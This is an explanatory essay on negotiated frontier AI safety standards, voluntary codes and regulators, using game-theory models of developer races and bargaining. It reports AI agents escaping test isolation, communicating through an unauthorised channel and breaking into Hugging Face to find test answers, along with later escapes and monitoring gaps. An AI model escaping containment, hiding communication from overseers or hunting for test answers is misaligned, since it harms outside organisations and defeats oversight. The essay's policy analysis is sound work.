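# Setting AI safety standards through industry bargaining and an independent regulator

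## Safety standards for frontier AI and the bodies that can set them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The leading examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are general-purpose: the same model can write software, answer biology questions and operate other programs on a user's behalf. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) lists the dangers that the companies rank highest: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models that act harmfully on their own. A safety standard states how a developer must build, test, secure or release a model, so that somebody can check whether the developer has complied.

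Developers have so far written most of the detailed safety requirements, each for its own company, while competing for the same customers and investors. One possible remedy is for them to negotiate a common standard, which an independent regulator would approve and enforce. The regulator would be a public body with legal powers, and neither the firms nor the government of the day could dictate its decisions. If the firms failed to agree, it would impose its own standard.

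### What a standard can require

An outcome requirement specifies a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, a standard might require a developer to be able to halt any research run within a fixed time of an order to stop. OpenAI claims it can already do this. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November 2026 Chinese news report by IT之家, says the company has built a "Control Room" that cuts off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds. An inspector could test this claim by ordering the company to stop a run.

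A requirement can also depend on a test result. Thomas gives a hypothetical case in which a model scores above a set threshold on a benchmark for biological risk. The developer would then have to submit the results of further tests before release, and if those were inadequate, add safeguards or withhold the model.

Process requirements prescribe steps that developers must take whatever their tests show. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that such rigour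 is hard to achieve for AI models.

Australia's planned law on frontier AI would include disclosure requirements. The government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the proposed duties, which include rapidly notifying the government of incidents and publishing each company's safety and security framework. The plan is still a proposal, with no draft legislation, thresholds or starting date.

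The four kinds of standard differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Missing documents are easy to spot, but a developer can file every required document and still run a dangerous experiment. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but Thomas points out that a public body that sets only outcomes must repeat the private auditors' work, because it has to run its own tests to know whether their results are valid. He thinks process requirements are easier to verify.

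Whoever drafts a standard must also decide how specific to make it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would serve its aim. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close oversight, building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules over time. This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives diverge from the public interest. Principles also leave more to the judgement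 of whoever assesses compliance, since two rivals can both promise to be "safe and secure" and then behave quite differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in computing environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The model chiefly responsible was a research model for internal use only. Its agents (copies of the model that each carry out a task on a computer) escaped the isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and by 11 July were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's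 monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

A common standard on containment would cover how developers isolate models under test, what monitoring they run, and who has authority to stop an experiment. OpenAI had not applied all the protections of its public products to these internal tests, and it was not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitors knowing about the incident. It now requires such monitoring for all training runs and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools. For the most severe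 alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Both rules are precise enough for an outsider to check, but they bind only OpenAI, which can change them at any time.

The reporting half of a standard would define what counts as an incident, whom the developer must tell, and how soon. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. If a standard had required developers to report unauthorised internet access by a model under test, the reporting period would have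 begun more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

A standard could also fix the scope of any investigation in advance. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the request covered only 7 to 13 July, so it excluded the warnings in May.

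Despite OpenAI's new controls, a model in training again gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. In another case, agents got into a government health website, and Australia's government has called OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the company's investigations show a need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. OpenAI has a commercial reason to argue this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which rivals without such monitoring avoid. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive,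 Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, similarly complained that the company had halted training, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### What triggers extra safeguards at three companies

In principle, OpenAI could find out by reading its rivals' safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link levels of capability to safeguards. These frameworks have much in common. A survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that twelve developers have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and that eight, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting development plans. The frameworks are less alike in exactly what makes each company add safeguards.

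At Google DeepMind the trigger is a "critical capability level", which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version of 17 April) defines as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has foreseen. Because Google tests only at intervals, it also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google carries out an analysis and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may instead move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. A further tier, the "tracked capability level", covers risks that are significant but less than severe.

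OpenAI grades its models' capabilities against thresholds it sets in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's model Astra as the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI had said before the designation that it was rewriting the framework.

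Anthropic's position has changed the most. Thomas says the company abandoned its guarantee on new model releases because it made little sense for one firm to make commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing, its strongest safeguard, therefore depends on how close its competitors are as well as on what the model can do.

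Nobody can place these triggers on a single scale. Google and OpenAI both use the word "critical", but Google applies it to routes to harm it has identified itself and OpenAI to a described level of skill, so a model could cross one company's line well before the other's. OpenAI has suggested basing common thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

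A containment standard would also need a trigger that works during training and testing, because the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. By contrast, Google carries out its critical capability assessment before a model's first external release, and for misuse risks it requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders will use the model. It protects model files earlier and covers some high-risk internal uses under a separate heading.

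Some frameworks also take rivals' conduct into account, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on separate frameworks. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how strong their safeguards are. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google's release is likely to add little harm. This reasoning is sound for a single firm, but if several firms adopt it, one developer that relaxes its safeguards gives the others grounds to relax theirs, and none of them breaks a commitment. Google acknowledges that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

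### Four tasks and five arrangements

Someone has to write a common standard, decide which companies it covers, check compliance and punish breaches. One body can do all of this, or several can share the work. OpenAI wrote its own framework. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data. None of the four can fine OpenAI. California sued the company in the same month, alleging that the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Australia would deliberately divide the work, with the law settling which companies are covered,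 a new regulator enforcing it, and the country's AI Safety Institute supplying technical expertise.

The five arrangements in use or under discussion differ in who holds each task. A company's own framework is a policy that one developer writes for itself. A voluntary industry code is a common text that developers may sign, and no body has power over the signatories. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments, is one such code. Signing the EU's code of practice is also optional, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory.

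A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body of industry members that writes and enforces rules for them. American nuclear operators created one after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight. SAFA would also be an SRO. The line between an SRO and a voluntary code is blurred. Thomas calls the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association through which developers coordinate on risk, a "proto-SRO".

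Supervised self-regulation places a self-regulatory organization (SRO) under a public regulator that approves its rules and reviews its sanctions. Thomas models this on FINRA, which American securities brokers must join. FINRA drafts rules, examines members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and hears appeals. Under direct regulation, a public agency writes and enforces the detailed standard itself.

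| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches | Decides who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The developer | The developer, or assessors it invites | Nobody, under the framework itself | Each developer, for itself |
| Voluntary industry code | Developers jointly, sometimes with a government | Each signatory, or assessors it chooses | Nobody, under the code itself | Each developer, by signing or declining |
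| SRO | The industry body | The industry body | The industry body, up to expulsion | The industry body sets terms of entry; firms choose whether to join |
| Supervised self-regulation | The SRO, with the regulator's approval | The SRO, with the regulator overseeing it | The SRO, subject to appeal; the regulator may also act | The legislature |
| Direct regulation | A public agency, within a statute | The agency, or private verifiers it licenses | The agency or the courts | The legislature, or the agency under powers it receives |

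In the first three arrangements, developers can choose not to join, and the developer with the most to gain from cutting safety has the strongest reason to stay out. Thomas argues that compulsory membership removes this problem, because no firm then falls behind its competitors by investing in safety. He advocates the supervised model but admits that it would work differently for AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Such a body would need strong independent directors and a regulator willing to intervene.

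A negotiated standard backed by an independent regulator falls between the last two rows of the table. The firms propose the text, as in supervised self-regulation, because they know most about their own models. The regulator enforces it, as in direct regulation. The regulator also has a fallback standard, which it will impose if the firms reach no acceptable agreement. Firms that know what the fallback contains can compare it with any draft they are negotiating.

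## Why competing developers choose less safety than they would all prefer

A regulator that can impose a standard is worth having only if developers would otherwise choose too little safety. The argument that they would has four premises: safety work takes time or money, rivals gain when a careful firm is late, much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders, and developers have no enforceable agreement to take more care. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI at the time, describe the result in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

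### Four premises and their weak points

Careful development takes staff and computing power that a company could use for a faster or more capable product. Askell and colleagues also count the revenue a company loses by deciding not to build some systems. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, warned in its listing documents that safety measures could cost revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

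Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputes that safety is a net cost. He expects trust and alignment (whether a system does what its users intend) to become the main things that set models apart, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a similar pressure in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. These pressures are real, but they act on what customers and recruits can see. Customers who notice an unreliable agent still can't tell how well a company isolates a research model that it never sells, and a model of that kind led the break-in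 at Hugging Face.

Rivals gain from a careful firm's delay if being early brings a lasting advantage. An early company can make it costly for customers to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Mark adds, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a company that releases later loses customers, and may then lose the funding from investors that it needs to train its next model. But later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait to see what regulators require. Askell and colleagues accept that these advantages may outweigh those of being early, and say their analysis covers only races with at least a moderate reward for being first. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's view that this probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Yet the delay evidently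 did not ruin the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

The premise best supported by events in 2026 is that outsiders bear much of the harm. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins at outside organisations, three by Anthropic's models, three by Google's and one by Meta's. Zuckerberg responds that companies are liable for the damage their systems do. Liability does work in other industries, and Askell and colleagues think that liability, regulation and market pressure together explain why drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so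 the threat of a lawsuit deters it less when the damage would be greatest. The threat is also weak when harm is spread thinly over many people or can't be traced to one firm.

Even a monopolist would spend too little on preventing harm to others. Competition lowers safety further, below the level firms would choose for their own sake. If developers solved only the competitive problem, they might still agree on a standard that suited them but left the public exposed, which is a reason to have a regulator approve the standard.

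Developers may hesitate even to discuss an enforceable safety agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of action under American competition law can deter them from working together. Still, rivals sometimes cooperate without a contract that penalizes breaches. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards, so that each could test the other's. The arrangement was fragile, however, and iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

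### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers below represent how much each firm values each outcome, all things considered, with firm A's payoff first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both choose to be fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to be fast, because that is the only pair of choices where neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Telling A that B is careful does not help, since A would still get more by being fast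 (5 instead of 3).

If the payoff for choosing speed against a careful rival falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A prefers care against a careful rival, because care gives it 3 and speed gives it 2. The payoff could fall this way if customers deserted a firm that cut corners while a safer product was on sale, or if the head start turned out to be worth less than the firms had thought. A fine on every fast firm would also lower the payoff of 1 that A gets when both firms are fast. Without such a fine, A still prefers speed against a fast rival, by 1 to 0. This is an assurance game, and it has two equilibria in which the firms make definite choices, one with both careful and one with both fast.

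Which outcome the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care is then worth 3p to A, and speed is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should be careful if p is above one half. If each firm can credibly show that it is being careful, that can be enough to make the other want to be careful too, without any threat of a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3p and speed is worth 5p + (1 − p), so A does better by choosing speed at every value of p.

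Developers in the assurance game can still easily end up cutting safety, even though none of them wants to cut it for its own sake. If A needs all four rivals to be careful, and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of being careful, then the probability p that all four are careful is only about 0.41, and A should be fast.

Askell and colleagues use the same calculation to identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the example:

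- *High trust*: each firm thinks it likely that the other will be careful (a higher p).
- *Shared upside*: both gain more when both are careful (a higher 3).
- *Low exposure*: a firm loses less if it is careful alone (a higher 0).
- *Low advantage*: a firm gains less by rushing past a careful rival (a lower 5).
- *Shared downside*: both lose more when both are fast (a lower 1).

Exposure can matter a great deal. In the assurance game, if being careful alone left a firm with −4 instead of 0, the firm would have to be more than 83% sure that its rival would be careful before choosing to be careful itself. Shared downside does not always make both firms careful. Suppose both believe that a race would end badly for them, so that mutual speed is worth −1, while the reward for rushing past a careful rival stays at 5. Each then wants to be careful if the other is fast and fast if the other is careful,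 and the likely result is that one firm races while the other holds back. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this type, more trust weakens a firm's reason to cooperate.

They also admit that the choice between two options is a simplification. Firms can invest in safety to varying degrees, it may be unclear whether a practice breaks an understanding, and a company can fall short unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of neglecting safety.

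### When the firms meet again

Firms that compete for years can punish each other later for what they do now. Suppose that both play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and that each is careful until the other rushes and fast for ever after. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Permanent care is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that rushes gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Care is at least as good if

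3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction divides what a firm gains in the round when it cheats by the difference between its payoff from successful cheating and its payoff during the punishment that follows. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the firms can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer.

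The discount factor reflects both a firm's patience and the chance that there will be another round. If a firm values next year's profits at 95% of this year's and sees a 40% chance that somebody wins the race permanently before then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and cooperation can hold. If it puts that chance at 50%, its discount factor falls to 0.475, and the threat of later punishment no longer deters it from defecting. A permanent lead would probably also be worth more than 5. If it were worth 13, the required discount factor would be 10/12, or about 0.83. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when firms believe the race is nearly over.

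That belief is no longer unusual among developers. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei thinks AI systems may soon be able to develop their own successors. Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once, which would give developers weaker reasons to cooperate. They also considered a definite finishing line speculative, and suggested that developers might instead face a perpetual race to stay ahead. Developers in a perpetual race would have much stronger reasons to cooperate.

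Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If a firm can cheat for two rounds before its rival finds out, the discount factor δ must satisfy δ² ≥ 0.5, so it must be at least about 0.71. Even very patient firms may fail to cooperate, because both firms always choosing speed is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues observe, so the firms still need reasons to trust each other.

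### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one team builds the first AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

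A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' abilities differ so widely that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

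In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has only added a risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With more teams, each has less to lose by lowering its safety, because it was less likely to win anyway.

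If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters. The leader can choose a safety level equal to that gap divided by e without making it worthwhile for the second team to take more risks to catch up. The leader can therefore be completely safe when it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

With enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

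| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

The race becomes more dangerous as more teams join and as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

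There are exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and they are less likely to win against more opponents. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than capability, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

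These percentages are not estimates of real risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety and speed trade off at a fixed rate, that only one team wins, and that a disaster leaves a team with a payoff no worse than 0. They leave out liability, customers and negotiation. The model indicates only the direction of each factor's effect, and even that depends on the assumptions.

The result about knowledge is consistent with the assurance game, where information helped, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Teams in the race model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas firms in an assurance game need to know how careful the others are. A regulator could require proof that developers follow containment rules without publishing how close each of them is to its next advance. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an evaluator who checks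 safeguards on an unreleased model also learns what the model can do.

### What the developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, blaming the speed of its competitors. This decision fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because in both games a firm facing a fast rival gets a payoff of 0 from care and 1 from speed. The best choice differs between the games only when a firm expects its rivals to be careful, in which case speed is still better in a prisoner's dilemma but care is better in an assurance game. Anthropic expected its rivals to be fast, so its decision doesn't show which game it was in.

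The race model matches Anthropic's new policy more closely. The policy now makes a pause depend on Anthropic's lead, and the leader in the model likewise gives up some of its lead for safety. Such a policy protects least when developers are close together, as they are now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

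The events of the autumn are harder to explain this way. Besides halting training for 11 days in September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, as KTVU reports. Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. If either of the two-firm games were played only once, a firm that expected its rivals to continue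 at full speed would have done none of these things.

The payoffs in the example may be wrong, and after a serious incident a firm may gain more from care than from speed, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's 11-day stop followed a new escape by one of its models, when the company also had lawsuits and regulators to consider. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei says no incident prompted its delay. Anthropic may instead have given up some time so that rivals would later follow or legislators would act. Or it may have had a large enough lead to give up six weeks of it.

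The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. If so, it reveals little about how a firm would behave when restraint meant large losses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how far it moved. The company's listing documents had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. Meanwhile, new versions of Anthropic's existing models came out on 9 November, and smaller-scale research continued. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced funds to buy.

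Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and did not ask other companies to do the same. Zuckerberg argues from this that firms already have enough reason to act alone. In terms of the example, he thinks care is the better choice whether rivals are careful or fast, so there is no collective action problem to solve. The delay shows that a developer will sometimes wait without an agreement, but not that the wait was long enough, or that Meta would have waited if it had stood to lose more customers. Meta also disclosed in August that Muse had broken into another company during a security test, because a misconfiguration gave it access to the internet. This may have been an honest mistake rather than a decision to save money, so it is poor evidence of a race to the bottom, but it does count against the claim that existing incentives produce enough care.

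Anthropic's proposals are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view. On its own, the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. If the proposal is sincere, Anthropic would accept a much longer delay under a common rule than it will adopt alone, as one would expect if competition keeps it from waiting longer. But as one of the leading developers, it may instead want a rule that would hurt its rivals more than itself, and the proposal alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is true.

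There is one piece of evidence that developers are in an assurance game. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman then said that OpenAI would do something similar, and by November OpenAI had named four organisations. No law required either company to do this. However, admitting evaluators does not by itself delay a training run, so OpenAI gave up little by following. It would be much stronger evidence if one developer delayed for several months and a rival did the same in response.

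## How developers bargain over a common standard

A developer that delays a model in the hope that its rivals will follow may find that none of them does. In coordinated bargaining, the firms in an industry instead negotiate a common standard, and each accepts limits on itself in exchange for the same limits on the others.

Consultation and lobbying lack this exchange. An authority that consults firms collects their opinions but can decide without their consent. A firm that lobbies asks officials for the rule that suits it and promises nothing in return. Technical standardisation comes closer, since rivals sit on a committee and write a common text. But many technical standards exist so that products fit together, and firms adopt them because other firms have and because an incompatible product, such as a plug that fits no socket, would gain them nothing. With a safety standard, a company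 may well gain by skipping a test that all its rivals perform.

Firms often present rule-writing as purely technical to play down who gains and who loses, as Meyer (2012) observes in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a study of European freight containers. For example, whether a developer must investigate an alert within 30 minutes or within a day determines how many people each company must keep on duty at night, even though it looks like an engineering detail.

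### What happens if the talks fail

The disagreement point is what each developer gets if the talks fail. No developer has a reason to sign an agreement that would leave it worse off than that. If the talks fail and there is no regulator, each developer keeps its own safety framework and the race continues, whereas with a regulator the fallback standard takes effect.

Failed talks can also lead to a political fight. *The Impact of Voluntary Environmental Agreements on Firmns’ Incentives for Technology Adoption* (Lehmann, 2000) models talks between a regulator and an industry that can walk out and contest the planned rule politically. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, polluters and environmentalists both lobby the legislature, and their efforts determine how likely a strict law is. A developer with a large lobbying budget can therefore improve its disagreement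 point and bargain harder.

### Three firms and one standard

Suppose that firms A, B and C negotiate over the strictness, s, of a standard that will bind all three. Each firm values the standard at

10s − c·s²/2.

The first term is the benefit. Each unit of strictness is worth 10 to each firm, because rivals can no longer undercut it and an accident that would discredit the whole industry becomes less likely. The second term is the cost, which rises faster than strictness. The firms differ only in c, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. C might be a company with little computing power to spare for monitoring. Each firm's favourite standard is s = 10/c, where another unit of strictness would cost as much as it is worth.

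If talks fail and there is no fallback, the firms have no standard, which is worth 0 to each of them. A firm therefore accepts any s up to 20/c, the point where its costs equal its benefit. That limit is 20 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C, so if all three must agree, no standard above 4 can pass.

Now suppose a regulator will impose s = 8 if the talks fail. That standard is worth 48 to A, 16 to B and −80 to C. A accepts a standard only if 10s − s²/2 ≥ 48, which rearranges to (s − 8)(s − 12) ≤ 0, so it accepts anything from 8 to 12. B accepts 2 to 8, and C accepts anything up to 8. The only standard all three accept is 8. C strongly prefers a laxer standard, but A has no reason to accept one because it can get 8 by refusing to agree.

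Imposition may also harm the firms in ways unrelated to how strict the rule is. A regulator that knows the models less well than they do may demand unsuitable tests, and the firms may spend months in court. If these problems reduce the value of an imposed standard by 15 for each firm, an imposed 8 is worth only 33 to A, 1 to B and −95 to C, and all three will accept more to avoid imposition.

| Firm | Favourite s | Accepts with no fallback | Accepts if the regulator will impose 8 | Accepts if imposing 8 also costs each firm 15 |
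|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (c = 1) | 10 | 0 to 20 | 8 to 12 | 4.2 to 15.8 |
| B (c = 2) | 5 | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| C (c = 5) | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8.5 |
| All three | – | 0 to 4 | 8 only | 4.2 to 8.5 |

The threat raises the strictest possible agreement from 4 to about 8.5, but the firms can now settle well below the 8 that the regulator wanted. The Nash bargaining solution, a common prediction, is that they will choose the standard that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. They would then settle at about 2.8 with no fallback and about 6.1 under the threat with the extra cost.

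The regulator therefore needs the power to reject an agreement as well as to impose a standard. If it refuses anything below 8, the firms still have a reason to agree on 8, because each saves 15 by avoiding imposition. They must also believe that the regulator will impose a standard if they fail to agree. If they thought it equally likely to impose 8 or to do nothing, the strictest standard they could agree on would fall to about 6.8.

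### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of threat the "shadow of hierarchy", a term that the German scholar Fritz Scharpf popularized. Private parties negotiate with each other knowing that a government could decide for them.

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined voluntary agreements in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation prompted industries to regulate themselves. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) reports that German energy companies made voluntary agreements when they faced a possible carbon tax, and that Norwegian firms did so when they faced a packaging tax.

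The evidence that such agreements achieve much is weaker. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes, including agreements that firms negotiate with governments. Where studies detected an effect on firms' behaviour, it was generally small. The programmes worked best when the government checked members' claims and mandatory regulation was a real prospect. This is roughly what the example suggests, since firms under threat will agree to something, but not necessarily to as much as the regulator would have imposed.

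Dawson and Segerson also show how a threat against a whole industry can let some firms avoid cutting emissions. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants a total of 16, and will otherwise charge both firms a tax of $4 per unit. If both cut their emissions to 8, each earns $96. If one cuts to 6 and the other stays at 10, the first earns $84 and the second $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves them with $64 each. A firm whose rival does nothing earns more by making the whole cut itself than by paying the tax, so in equilibrium one firm cuts to 6 while the other stays at 10.

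The regulator in that example gets the total it wanted, but a regulator of frontier AI would not, because one developer's excellent containment does not stop another developer's model from escaping. An AI regulator should therefore threaten each firm that fails to meet the standard, and keep the threat in place even after most of the industry has signed.

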